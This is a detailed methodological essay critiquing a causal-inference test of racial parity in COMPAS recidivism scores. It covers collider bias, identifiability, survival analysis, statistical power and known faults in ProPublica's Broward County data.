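Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the axiom conflates two kinds of equality between groups: equal potential at birth and equal abilities by the time someone makes a decision about them. They use "life's bias" for the inequalities, such as those in schooling or parents' income, that can turn equal potential into unequal ability, and "measurement bias" for distortions that arise later, when someone measures the abilities.

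In these terms, the claim that no racial group is inherently more prone to crime is about potential at birth. It is compatible with large differences in adult behaviour, which the graph can represent through U. Measurement bias is harder to reconcile with leaving out the arrow. An arrest is a measurement of offending, and if officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that bias is an effect of perceived race on τ. Friedler and colleagues note that people who suspect biased measurements often also assume that groups are equal. Anyone who held both views about policing would have a reason to draw the arrow that Han and colleagues leave out.

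### How much can context absorb?

One way to justify leaving out the arrow is to count police behaviour as part of the context U, and Han and colleagues do include the intensity of enforcement after release. This works for the number of patrols in a neighbourhood, which affects everyone who lives there, but not for an officer's reaction to an individual's perceived race, which is an effect of D. Including that reaction in U would make the unequal treatment an indirect effect of race instead of a direct one, but it would require an arrow from D to U, which the graph also lacks.

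An analyst could define U as everything apart from the score that affects rearrest. No evidence could then count against leaving out the arrow from race to rearrest, since any newly discovered link between them would become part of U. But finding that U affects rearrest would tell a policymaker very little, because the cause could be a shortage of housing or a biased patrol officer. The assumption has definite content only if the analyst can say in advance what U leaves out.

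### The score as a source of information

The graph has an arrow from U to τ, which contradicts the idea that the score carries all the relevant information about a defendant. The 2025 version of the paper still described the algorithm-based decision as "fully informative (but likely biased)", but Han and colleagues dropped this description when they revised it.

The old wording made the assumption harder to defend. Suppose a tool worked out everyone's risk perfectly on a ten-point scale and then added two points for Black defendants. The score would be biased, but it would also be fully informative to anyone who knew a defendant's race, because they could recover the true risk. Among defendants with a score of 5, the true risk would be 3 for Black defendants and 5 for white defendants. Race would therefore still help to predict rearrest among defendants with the same score, unless U contained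 whatever the true risk depended on.

If "fully informative" instead meant that nothing else about a defendant helps to predict rearrest once the score is known, the phrase came close to assuming the null hypothesis that Han and colleagues were testing, that context has no direct effect on rearrest. The revised paper describes the score band much more modestly, as a proxy for the justice system's decisions and a summary of the background information available to the system.

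The revision still leaves out the arrow, but U now has to include more. The low band covers scores from 1 to 4, and a defendant who scores 4 is presumably more likely to be arrested again than one who scores 1. If Black defendants in the low band tend to score nearer 4, race will predict rearrest within the band for a reason unrelated to housing or jobs. Without the claim that the band is fully informative, U has to include these differences in score.

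### Calibration, base rates and race-blind scores

The missing arrow is easy to confuse with calibration and other properties that people look for in a risk tool. A tool is calibrated within the low band if Pr(τ ≤ 2 | D = d, M = low), with τ in years, is the same for Black and white defendants. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS was roughly that it was calibrated in this way. Calibration compares all Black and white defendants in a band, whereas the missing arrow concerns those who also share the same context.

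Calibration and the absence of a direct effect of race can each hold without the other. In the housing table, when only housing matters, race has no direct effect, but the tool is badly calibrated, with rearrest rates of 30% and 20% in the same band. When housing and perceived race offset each other, the tool is perfectly calibrated at 30%, yet being seen as Black adds 10 percentage points to the chance of rearrest at either level of housing. A tool that rated Black defendants more harshly could produce this kind of offset through the collider path.

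Leaving out the arrow does not imply equal base rates, meaning equal values of Pr(τ ≤ 2 | D = d) across all defendants. The Broward rates of 51% and 39% are compatible with leaving it out, because context and score could produce the whole difference. Base rates also depend on what courts do. As Imai and Jiang point out, groups can have the same mix of types but different base rates. Suppose each of two groups consists of 100 people who would commit a new crime only if released. If a judge detains 60 people in one group and 30 in the other, the groups will have 40 and 70 new offenders.

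A race-blind tool doesn't use race as an input. The PSA, for example, uses criminal history and age but not race or gender. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court staff gave the judge the PSA only in even-numbered cases. In preliminary data on 1,891 cases, providing the PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. As with COMPAS, race can still affect the score through the criminal record. Leaving race out of the formula also doesn't change how police treat people after release, so a court could adopt a race-blind tool in a county where perceived race had a large direct effect on rearrest.

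### The race multiplier in the kidney formula

Until recently, one of the most common formulas in American medicine explicitly included race. Laboratories calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the two common equations also raised the result for Black patients, by 21.2% in the older equation (MDRD) and 15.9% in the newer one (CKD-EPI). Under the newer equation, a blood test that gave a white patient an eGFR of 55 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex an eGFR of about 64 (55 × 1.159). Doctors commonly treat a persistent value below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the multiplier could determine whether a patient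 was diagnosed.

The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that doctors once attributed this to greater muscle mass. Even if that explanation were right, it would not show a direct effect of race on creatinine, because in a graph with muscle mass as a node, the link between race and creatinine could run entirely through that node. The race term in the formula would be a crude substitute for a measurement of muscle mass that the laboratory did not have.

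In September 2021, a joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a version of the newer equation refitted without race (National Kidney Foundation, *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, 2021). The task force was choosing the inputs to a formula, so it did not have to decide whether the average difference in creatinine was real. Han and colleagues, however, make a claim about what causes rearrest when they leave out the arrow, and that claim could be false whatever inputs COMPAS uses.

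The task force also recommended wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, alongside creatinine. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of people in England with moderate kidney disease, gives a reason to think this was the more important change. The study found that the new race-free creatinine equation was less accurate for Black participants than for white participants, but it found no evidence of a difference in accuracy between ethnic groups for equations that included cystatin C. A better measurement had corrected the error that the race multiplier was meant to correct. An auditor in Broward County has no comparable measurement of context, and so cannot test whether race would still predict rearrest after accounting for context.

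## What does the missing arrow let an auditor test?

Han and colleagues use the missing arrow to draw a conclusion about context, which the Broward data barely record. If race has no direct effect on rearrest, but police rearrest Black defendants in the low band sooner than white defendants in the same band, then something other than race and the band must explain the difference, and context is the only candidate in their graph.

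### Interventional racial parity

The argument starts from a standard of fairness. The justice system has interventional racial parity if, for every time t and every score band m,

Pr(τ > t | do(D = majority), M = m) = Pr(τ > t | do(D = minority), M = m)

If everyone perceived every defendant as white, the tool would place some defendants in band m. The left side is the share of that group who would have no new arrest by time t. The right side is the corresponding share if everyone perceived every defendant as Black. The 2025 version of the paper used the name "counterfactual racial parity", but "interventional" is more exact because the definition compares two populations and doesn't require any one person's outcome under both races.

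Race affects the score, so the low band would contain a partly different group of people if everyone looked white than if everyone looked Black. The definition therefore differs from the thought experiment that Han and colleagues use to introduce it, in which two people are identical except for their perceived race. In their graph, two such people in the same band always have the same prospects, because no arrow runs from D to τ. Parity can fail only because setting race changes who is in the band, and therefore how many of its members live in bad circumstances.

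### From the null hypothesis to matching curves

No auditor can set a defendant's race, so Han and colleagues look for something that observed data could contradict. Their null hypothesis, H₀, is that context directly affects neither time to rearrest (τ) nor time to a non-criminal return to custody (τ′). Their Theorem 3.2 shows that if H₀ holds, then for either race d,

Pr(τ > t | do(D = d), M = m) = Pr(τ > t | D = d, M = m) = Pr(τ > t | M = m)

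The proof takes four steps.

1. Delete the arrows U → τ and U → τ′, as H₀ requires.
2. List the paths that still join race to rearrest. The main ones are D → M → τ and D ⇠⇢ U → M → τ. There are also detours through the observed time, such as D → M → τ′ → T ← τ.
3. Hold the band fixed. M lies on all of these paths and is a collider on none of them, so fixing it blocks them all. It is still a collider between D and U, but U no longer leads on to τ. Within a band, race therefore gives no help in predicting rearrest, which is the second equality.
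4. Replace setting race with observing it. The second rule in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* permits this if, after the analyst deletes the arrows out of D, fixing M blocks every path that remains between D and τ. Without D → M, the remaining paths all begin with the dashed link and pass through M, so the rule applies and gives the first equality.

The last expression does not contain d, so the result is the same whichever race the intervention sets, and parity holds.

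One step in the printed proof of this result is slightly too strong. It assumes that the joint distribution of τ and U within a band is the same whether race is set or observed. But setting race removes the dashed link, which changes how many people in the band have, say, insecure housing. The two distributions are equal only after summing over U. The theorem still holds because U has no effect on τ under H₀.

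An auditor uses the theorem in reverse. If, in some band and at some time t,

Pr(τ > t | D = majority, M = m) ≠ Pr(τ > t | D = minority, M = m)

then H₀ is false. This contrapositive needs no data on context.

Deleting U → τ alone would make the curves for τ match. The second deletion matters because the auditor observes T rather than τ. If context affected only returns to custody, the observed times could differ by race even though τ did not. A difference in the records may therefore mean that context affects τ, τ′ or both.

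### How a gap can reverse under intervention

Rejecting H₀ is a modest result that is easy to overinterpret. An invented example shows what a gap within a band can hide. It uses Han and colleagues' graph, which has no arrow from D to τ. Of 1,000 white defendants, 30% are in disadvantaged context, compared with 70% of 1,000 Black defendants. The tool gives a low score to 80% of white defendants in good context and 40% of those in disadvantaged context. The corresponding shares for Black defendants are 60% and 20%. Within two years, police rearrest 10% of low-band defendants in good context and 30% of those in disadvantaged context, regardless of race.

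| | White, as observed | Black, as observed | Everyone set to white | Everyone set to Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in good context | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defendants in disadvantaged context | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low band, good context | 560 | 180 | 800 | 600 |
| Low band, disadvantaged context | 120 | 140 | 400 | 200 |
| Disadvantaged share of low band | 18% | 44% | 33% | 25% |
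| Rearrests in low band | 92 | 60 | 200 | 120 |
| Rearrest rate in low band | 13.5% | 18.8% | 16.7% | 15.0% |

In the observed data, the rearrest rate in the low band is 5.2 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Under intervention, the rate is 1.7 points lower when everyone is Black than when everyone is white. H₀ is false here because context triples the chance of rearrest, so a test with enough data would reject it. But an auditor who treated the observed gap as the effect of race would get the direction of that effect wrong.

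The reversal comes from the collider M. Setting race doesn't change context, so both intervened populations start with equal numbers of disadvantaged defendants and defendants in good context. Good context doubles the chance of a low score for a defendant seen as white and triples it for one seen as Black, so the ratio of disadvantaged to good context in the low band is 1 to 2 for defendants seen as white and 1 to 3 for those seen as Black. In the observed data, the tool scores defendants the same way, but the ratios start at 3 to 7 for white defendants and 7 to 3 for Black defendants, and the scoring narrows that difference without removing it.

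The tool in the example takes 20 percentage points off a Black defendant's chance of a low score in either context, which might look like a uniform penalty. What matters for the collider, though, is the ratio. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, write the chance of selection (here, of a low score) as

log Pr(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

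and prove that selecting on S = 1 multiplies the odds ratio between X and Y by exp(δ₃). If X stands for being Black and Y for good context, exp(δ₃) is 3/2. Among all defendants, the odds of good context are 0.18 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and within the low band they are 0.28 times as high, which is one and a half times the first figure.

If δ₃ is zero, selection does not change the odds ratio. This would happen if the tool halved a Black defendant's chance of a low score in both contexts, to 40% and 20%. Race and context would still both affect the score, but the rearrest rate in the low band would be 16.7% under either intervention. The distortion would instead appear among defendants who did not score low, of whom 75% would be disadvantaged if everyone were white and 57% if everyone were Black. An auditor therefore cannot rule out collider bias in a tool by examining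 only one band.

The most awkward result comes from a race-blind tool that uses the white figures, 80% and 40%, for everybody. Race then has no effect on the score or on rearrest, and parity holds exactly, at 16.7%. In the low band, the observed rate stays at 13.5% for white defendants but rises to 20.8% for Black defendants, because the band now includes 280 disadvantaged Black defendants instead of 140. Removing the racial penalty from the tool therefore widens the observed gap from 5.2 to 7.2 points.

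So unequal curves refute H₀ without showing that parity fails. Han and colleagues missed this distinction in the 2025 version of their paper, where they took a gap that emerged after several months to mean that their fairness standard "falters over longer periods".

### Collider bias in other records

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar pattern for decades. Babies of mothers who smoke have higher mortality overall than babies of non-smokers, but lower mortality among babies of low birth weight. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* traces the finding to Jacob Yerushalmy and reports the same reversal in comparisons of twins with single births and of Black with white infants. One explanation treats birth weight as a collider. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* explains that a smoker's baby may be small because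 of the smoking, while a non-smoker's small baby must be small for some other reason, possibly a birth defect with much worse consequences. Comparing only small babies therefore means comparing mild cases with severe ones. There are other explanations, including one that counts deaths against all the fetuses still at risk, so the case illustrates collider bias but doesn't prove that it accounts for the whole pattern.

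Police records have the same problem in a form closer to Broward. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) uses a graph in which race and an unmeasured variable U each affect both whether police stop someone and whether they use force. The records contain only stops, so every analysis of them conditions on the stop, which is a collider. The paper shows that the average effect of race on force among the people stopped can be negative even if being a minority raises both the chance of a stop and the chance of force after a stop.

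Suppose, for example, that 10% of the people police encounter are minority civilians and the rest are white. In each group, police would stop 30% of people only if they saw them as minority, 20% only if they saw them as white, and the rest in neither case. After a stop, they use force on 50% of those they see as minority and 40% of those they see as white. Across all encounters, being seen as minority raises the chance of force from 8% (0.2 × 40%) to 15% (0.3 × 50%). But in every 1,000 encounters, police stop 30 minority civilians and 180 white civilians. Police would not have stopped or used force on any of those white civilians had they seen them as minority, so among the people stopped, being seen as minority lowers the risk of force on average.

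To estimate the effect of race across all encounters, Zhao and colleagues multiply the ratio of force rates among recorded stops by a correction for how over-represented minorities are in those stops. If minorities make up 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, the correction is (0.8/0.2)/(0.25/0.75) = 12. Using New York's stop-and-frisk data, they conclude that ignoring the selection may understate the effect of race on police violence by a factor of ten or more, although they had to estimate the racial mix of encounters from imperfect surveys.

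An auditor of COMPAS has one advantage over researchers who study police stops, because the Broward data cover all three score bands and show how often each group receives a low score. But Zhao and colleagues' correction assumes that race is unrelated to the hidden causes of stops and force. The dashed link between race and context in Han and colleagues' graph allows such a relation, so counting the defendants in each band cannot correct the distortion.

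Whether an auditor should remove a collider's contribution to a disparity depends on the question. *The Target Study* (2022), a framework for measuring disparities in health, gives two reasons to count it. A group formed by selection may be meaningful in its own right, and whoever runs the selection can change it. Both reasons apply to the low band, since judges act on it and a court can replace the tool. The framework also allows for leaving the contribution out when selection favours the marginalised group, because it may then mask a disparity from other sources. In the worked example, it masks 2 of the 7.2 points that would appear with a race-blind tool. An auditor should report the 5.2-point gap unadjusted to describe how low-risk defendants fare, but should not use it to measure the effect of race.

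### A rival graph that fits the same data

So far the example has assumed that the arrow is missing. The next version keeps the defendants, their contexts and the original tool, but replaces U → τ with D → τ. Police in this version ignore where and how a released person lives. They rearrest 13.5% of the low-band defendants they see as white and 18.8% of those they see as Black.

The auditor's records are the same as before, with 680 white and 320 Black defendants in the low band, of whom police rearrest 92 and 60 respectively. Context has no effect on rearrest this time, so changing the mix of contexts in the band does not change the rearrest rates. The rates under intervention differ from the previous case and are 13.5% if everyone is white and 18.8% if everyone is Black. The observed gap is now entirely an effect of perceived race.

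| | Arrow left out, context affects rearrest | Arrow drawn, context has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, white | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Observed rate, Black | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Rate if everyone is set to white | 16.7% | 13.5% |
| Rate if everyone is set to Black | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Is H₀ true? | No | Yes |

A larger sample would not help the auditor choose between the two graphs, because both imply the same value for every frequency the auditor can observe. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* calls a causal quantity identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the same data give it the same value. If the assumptions do not specify whether race or context affects rearrest, the effect of setting race within a band is not identifiable.

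The best remedy for a county would depend on which graph is right. If the first graph is right, giving every low-band defendant good living conditions after release would bring rearrest down to 10% in both groups, and retraining police to ignore race would have no effect. If the rival graph is right, better living conditions would not change the rates, but the retraining could close the gap.

In the rival graph H₀ is true, yet the curves differ and an auditor applying Theorem 3.2 would reject it. The theorem itself is sound. Its proof relies on M blocking every path from race to rearrest, and no choice of band can block a direct arrow. Matching curves follow from two claims together:

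no direct effect of race, and no effect of context ⇒ matching curves

A mismatch shows that at least one of the claims is false. An auditor who keeps the first claim, that race has no direct effect, must reject the second, as Han and colleagues do. An auditor who was equally sure that context had no effect could use the same data to conclude that race has a direct effect.

The same applies to any statistical test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, explains that a P value measures how well the data fit the predictions of the tested hypothesis and all the other assumptions together. A tiny P value in the low band would be strong evidence that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but it would not show which.

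Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure admissible for a causal mechanism, within a class of models, if the measure is zero in every model of the class that lacks the mechanism. A non-zero value is then proof that the mechanism exists. The racial gap within a band is admissible for the effect of context if every graph in the class lacks an arrow from D to τ, but not if the class includes the rival graph, which has that arrow.

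*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two scenarios with identical data. In one, the best predictor combines race with a feature such as criminal history. In the other, it uses a single feature such as income, which affects the outcome directly and differs by race. The paper found that adding these features to the dataset hardly helps distinguish the scenarios without knowledge of what the features mean or how they cause one another. The Broward data raise the same difficulty, and the missing arrow supplies the causal knowledge they lack.

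H₀ was also a very strong claim. Because U has to include everything that affects both the score and rearrest, H₀ implies that a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old in the low band are equally likely to be rearrested within a year, as are people with and without an addiction. Few people who work with released defendants would believe that, so refuting H₀ is not very surprising. The stronger conclusion, that context accounts for the racial gap, depends even more on the missing arrow. Without the arrow, context has to explain the entire gap. If the arrow belongs in the graph, context could have a large effect on rearrest and still explain none of the gap, or could even be making the gap smaller.

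### The same move in econometrics

Econometricians use a similar test with an instrument, a variable that affects a treatment and has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose a clinic sends letters to randomly chosen patients, encouraging them to take a drug. Suppose also that the letter affects health only through the drug, and that patients who take the drug are otherwise no healthier or sicker than those who don't. Then, among patients who took the drug, those who got a letter should fare the same as those who didn't. In Han and colleagues' graph, race corresponds to the letter, the score band to the drug, and context to the hidden differences between patients.

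*Using an Instrumental Variable to Test for Unmeasured Confounding* (2016) uses the same approach as Han and colleagues. It assumes that the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome, which economists call the exclusion restriction, and uses that assumption to test for hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. Two later papers, *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data* (2022) and *Learning control variables and instruments for causal analysis in observational data* (2024), jointly test the assumptions that the instrument is valid and that there is no hidden confounding. Together, these assumptions imply that the instrument and outcome are independent given the treatment and any measured covariates. If they are not independent, either assumption may be false.

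Han and colleagues have to assume much more than the clinic does. The clinic chooses at random who gets a letter, so getting one is unrelated to a patient's earlier health, and it is fairly easy to believe that a letter doesn't affect the health of a patient who ignores it. Race, however, is linked to context before the tool produces any score. Police officers, probation officers and employers can also all see a released person's race and respond to it, so the study's design doesn't support the exclusion restriction.

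### When the curves match

The theorem shows that H₀ implies matching curves, but the curves can also match when H₀ is false. An auditor who finds no gap and concludes that context does no harm could therefore be wrong for several reasons.

Two effects can cancel each other and hide a failure of parity. Suppose that in the first graph, 39% of Black defendants are disadvantaged instead of 70%, and nothing else changes, so the tool is the original one and disadvantage still triples the chance of rearrest. The tool's harsher sorting of Black defendants then exactly offsets their worse circumstances. The rearrest rate in the low band is 13.5% for both groups, so no test could find a difference. Parity still fails, because the rate would be 14.2% with everyone set to white and 13.0% with everyone set to Black. A direct effect of race can also cancel an effect of context, as in the earlier housing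 table.

Context may also cause harm that does not differ by race. If 30% of each group were disadvantaged and the tool treated the two groups alike, police would rearrest 13.5% of each group in the low band, and the disadvantaged members of both groups would still face three times the risk of the others. A comparison by race can detect an effect of context only if the mix of contexts within the band differs by race.

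A test may also find no difference because the sample is too small. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that a conventional P value can count against a null hypothesis but never in its favour. In the 2025 version of their paper, Han and colleagues took the lack of a detectable racial difference in the first seven months to suggest "limited or no influence" of context, which goes further than a P value allows. Halsey recommends equivalence tests instead. An auditor would decide in advance on the smallest gap that matters, perhaps 2 percentage points, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. This could show that Black and white defendants in a band have nearly the same rearrest rates, but it would not rule out cancellation, which can produce identical rates in a sample of any size.

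## What did the test find in the Broward County data?

In the low band, Han and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that context has no effect on rearrest, but they did not reject it in the medium or high band. The low-band result is strong. The other two results leave much uncertain, because the test could have missed a moderate gap.

### The defendants and their follow-up

The study covers 8,690 Black and white defendants whom Broward County scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. Police rearrested 2,410 of them (28%) during follow-up. The data come from ProPublica, which counted a new arrest only if it led to a jail booking for an offence committed after the one that prompted the score. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count.

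The criminal records end on April 1, 2016, so follow-up can last up to 39 months for someone scored in January 2013 but only 15 for someone scored at the end of December 2014. Defendants who reach the end of the records without a new arrest are censored, as are those who return to custody for a missed probation meeting.

An invented example shows how survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such data, handles censoring. Suppose 100 people leave jail. Police rearrest 10 of them on day 50. On day 60 another 30 return to custody for missed meetings, and on day 100 police rearrest 12 of the remaining 60. Dividing 22 rearrests by 100 people gives 22%, which is too low because it assumes that none of the 30 would have had a new arrest. Leaving those 30 out gives 22/70, or 31%, which is too high because it ignores the 60 days they spent at liberty without one. The Kaplan–Meier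 method multiplies the shares of people who got past each arrest date:

90/100 × 48/60 = 72%

The estimated rearrest rate by day 100 is therefore 28%. This estimate is right if the 30 people would otherwise have been rearrested at the same rate as the 60 who remained.

### The log-rank statistic

The log-rank test compares two such curves over the whole follow-up. On each day when police rearrest someone in a band, the analyst works out how many of that day's rearrests would involve Black defendants if race made no difference:

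expected Black rearrests = all rearrests that day × (Black defendants still at risk / all defendants still at risk)

A defendant is "at risk" while free, under observation and not yet rearrested. If 1,000 Black and 1,500 white defendants are at risk on day 100 and police rearrest five people, the expected number of Black rearrests is two. If three of the five are Black, the day adds one to the running surplus. Censored defendants count as at risk until the day they leave observation.

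The statistic is the square of the total surplus divided by its variance:

χ² = (Σ observed − Σ expected)² / Σ V

With N₁ Black and N₀ white defendants at risk, N in all, and O rearrests, each day contributes

V = N₁ × N₀ × O × (N − O) / (N² × (N − 1))

which is about 1.2 on day 100 in the example. If the two curves are really the same, χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

The 2025 version of the paper listed proportional hazards among the conditions for a valid test. A hazard is the rate of rearrest among people still at risk, and hazards are proportional if the ratio between the two groups' rates stays constant over time. The test is valid without this condition, since identical curves always have a hazard ratio of 1, but the condition does affect the test's power, or chance of detecting a real gap. If Black defendants had more rearrests early on and white defendants had more later, the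 differences could cancel out.

### One test for every follow-up time

In the 2025 version, Han and colleagues repeated the log-rank test with increasingly long follow-up periods. In the low band, the p-value was below 0.05 from about seven months onward. In the medium and high bands, it stayed above 0.1. The low band of COMPAS's separate score for violent recidivism showed the same pattern, but this is hardly independent confirmation because the two scores cover largely the same people.

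Repeating a test makes a false positive more likely. If an analyst tests accumulating data ten times at equal intervals, using a 5% significance level each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The first version did not correct for this.

The revised paper uses a permutation test that covers all follow-up times at once. The analyst calculates the log-rank statistic for every follow-up time in a band and keeps the largest value. The analyst then shuffles the race labels among the defendants in the band, leaving their times and outcomes unchanged, and finds the largest value again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest value is at least as large as the one from the real data. The comparison is fair because the largest value is taken over the same follow-up times in the real and shuffled data.

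Shuffling treats race as unrelated to censoring as well as to rearrest. Under the null hypothesis, Han and colleagues' graph implies that race is unrelated to censoring by non-criminal returns to custody, but the graph has no variable for the date when the records end. If the county had scored more of its white low-band defendants late in 2014, that group would have had shorter follow-up for a reason unrelated to context, and the shuffled datasets would not reproduce the difference. A moderate imbalance could shift a borderline p-value but is unlikely to account for a very small one.

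### Results by band

The table shows the results alongside hazard ratios calculated from a regression ProPublica published in 2016. A ratio above 1 means a higher rate of rearrest for Black defendants. The 95% intervals are approximate because the calculation treats the estimates for the three bands as independent.

| Band | Black minus white share rearrested, Han and colleagues | Adjusted p-value, Han and colleagues | Hazard ratio from ProPublica's model |
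|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.3 points | 0.0005 | 1.32 (1.17 to 1.49) |
| Medium | 4.0 points | 0.41 | 1.11 (0.97 to 1.27) |
| High | 2.6 points | 0.66 | 1.09 (0.94 to 1.28) |

If race and rearrest were unrelated within the low band, a result this extreme would occur about 1 time in 2,000. Multiplying the p-value by three, to allow for testing three bands, still gives only 0.0015.

Han and colleagues measured the low-band gap with a Cox model, a regression for hazards. They estimate that the rate of rearrest is 1.25 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.43. If police rearrest 20% of white defendants over some period, a ratio of 1.25 means that they rearrest about 24% of Black defendants over the same period. The ends of the interval correspond to about 22% and 27%.

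The estimate of 1.25 requires a stronger assumption than the test. A Cox model assumes that censored people would have fared like similar people who stayed under observation. This assumption holds within a band under the null hypothesis, but it is in doubt once an auditor rejects that hypothesis, because context may then affect both rearrest and returns to custody. If people in bad circumstances leave the data early at different rates by race, the ratio will be too high or too low.

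The low-band gap was known before 2025. ProPublica had found it with a Cox model, which gave a somewhat larger ratio of 1.32, and had reported that Black defendants had higher rearrest rates in every risk category. ProPublica measured time from the day of the score and left out days in jail, returning people to the analysis afterwards, whereas Han and colleagues follow people from release until their first return to custody. Han and colleagues add the test across follow-up times and the causal interpretation of its result.

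### Could the test have missed gaps in the upper bands?

In the 2025 version, Han and colleagues found no significant difference in the medium and high bands, and took this to suggest that the scores "effectively capture recidivism patterns across racial groups" there. The raw figures don't support such a sharp contrast with the low band. The gap in the medium band (4.0 points, p = 0.41) is not much smaller than the gap in the low band (5.3 points, p = 0.0005).

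One reason is that the same percentage-point increase gives a smaller hazard ratio when rearrest is common. Going from 15% to 20% multiplies the hazard by 1.37, but going from 45% to 50% multiplies it by only 1.16. The upper bands also each contain fewer people, and a smaller share of them are white. In the file that ProPublica used for its two-year comparison, the low band has 1,522 Black and 1,600 white defendants, while the medium and high bands together have 2,174 Black and 854 white defendants. An uneven split makes a comparison less precise, although the higher rearrest rates in these bands partly compensate by providing more events.

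ProPublica's standard errors allow a rough estimate of the test's power. Han and colleagues' interval for the hazard ratio in the low band is about 14% wider than ProPublica's on the log scale. If their intervals in the other bands are wider by the same proportion, a single log-rank test at the 5% level would detect a true hazard ratio of 1.25 about 83% of the time in the medium band and 70% in the high band. For a ratio of 1.1, close to ProPublica's estimates for these bands, those rates would fall to about 24% and 18%. A test that allows for every follow-up time would usually have somewhat less power.

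The non-rejections are therefore moderate evidence against a gap as large as the one in the low band, but almost no evidence against a gap half that size.

Showing that the racial gap differs between bands requires testing the difference directly, even when the result is significant in one band and not in another. ProPublica did this by adding terms for the combination of race and band to its model. The p-values were 0.058 for medium against low and 0.057 for high against low. The racial gap may well be larger among low-risk defendants, but these data don't establish that, and an explanation that applies only to the low band may be explaining a difference that doesn't exist.

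### Why day 270 is not when the gap begins

With the new test, the low-band gap is detectable from day 270, or about nine months. In the first version, it was detectable from about seven months. Both versions use ProPublica's records, and the date moved later when the test became stricter.

To see why, suppose that the hazard ratio in a low band is exactly 1.25 from the first day after release, and that the band is half Black and half white. The number of rearrests that an ordinary 5% test typically needs before it detects the gap is

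(2 × 1.96 / ln 1.25)² ≈ 309

Black defendants face the same disadvantage from the first day in every case, but the time needed to detect the gap depends on the number of defendants and the test's threshold. If there is one rearrest per day of follow-up, the gap becomes detectable around day 309. In a county with twice as many defendants, it becomes detectable around day 155, and in one with half as many, around day 620. If an analyst raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.5 to allow for repeated testing, the date in the first county moves to around day 500.

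A constant disadvantage also widens the gap between the curves over time. With a hazard ratio of 1.25, the gap is about 1.2 percentage points when police have rearrested 5% of white defendants, and 4.3 points when they have rearrested 20%. A widening gap is therefore not evidence for the 2025 version's proposal that the disadvantage itself grows as inequalities compound. To support that proposal, an analyst would have to show that the hazard ratio is higher in later months than in earlier ones.

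Han and colleagues acknowledge in the revised paper that shorter follow-up gives the test less power. They treat the date as a measure of how much follow-up is needed to demonstrate the disparity, which may have begun on day 1 or on day 200.

### Faults in the ProPublica data

The best-known fault in the data does not affect this study. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year file wrongly included 998 people scored after April 1, 2014, who had less than two years of follow-up because the records end on April 1, 2016. ProPublica kept these people, who had a new arrest, but removed those who did not. This raised the two-year rearrest rate in the file from 36.2% to 45.1%.

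The correction changes several figures from the 2016 dispute. The rearrest rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. Among those with a medium or high score, the share rearrested falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates stay at 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. The correction also doesn't affect Chouldechova's argument, since the two groups still have different rearrest rates.

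A survival analysis doesn't need a two-year cutoff, because it includes each defendant for as long as the records cover them. Han and colleagues' 8,690 defendants could not have come from the two-year file, which has only 7,214 people of all races. Their total is close to the 8,716 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's own Cox analysis, which had no cutoff. When Barenstein fitted a survival curve to the full file, the rearrest rate at two years was 34%, compared with 46% in the faulty two-year file.

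Another difficulty with the corrected figures is the width of the bands. Among defendants with medium or high scores combined, the racial gap is about 6 percentage points, larger than the 4.0 and 2.6 points that Han and colleagues found in the two bands separately. The samples and follow-up periods differ, but a combined group would tend to show a larger gap anyway, because a larger share of its Black members than of its white members have high scores. The low band may have the same problem, because white defendants' scores cluster towards the bottom of the scale. Comparing defendants with the same score out of ten would remove the part of the gap caused by the width of the bands.

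Other faults in the full file could affect a survival analysis. Barenstein found that ProPublica had dropped the last 756 people on its list for no apparent reason. ProPublica also dropped 719 people for whom it could not find case or arrest information, some of whom were among the 756. These losses would bias the comparison only if they depended on both race and rearrest within a band. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Errors equally common in both groups would usually make a real gap look smaller.

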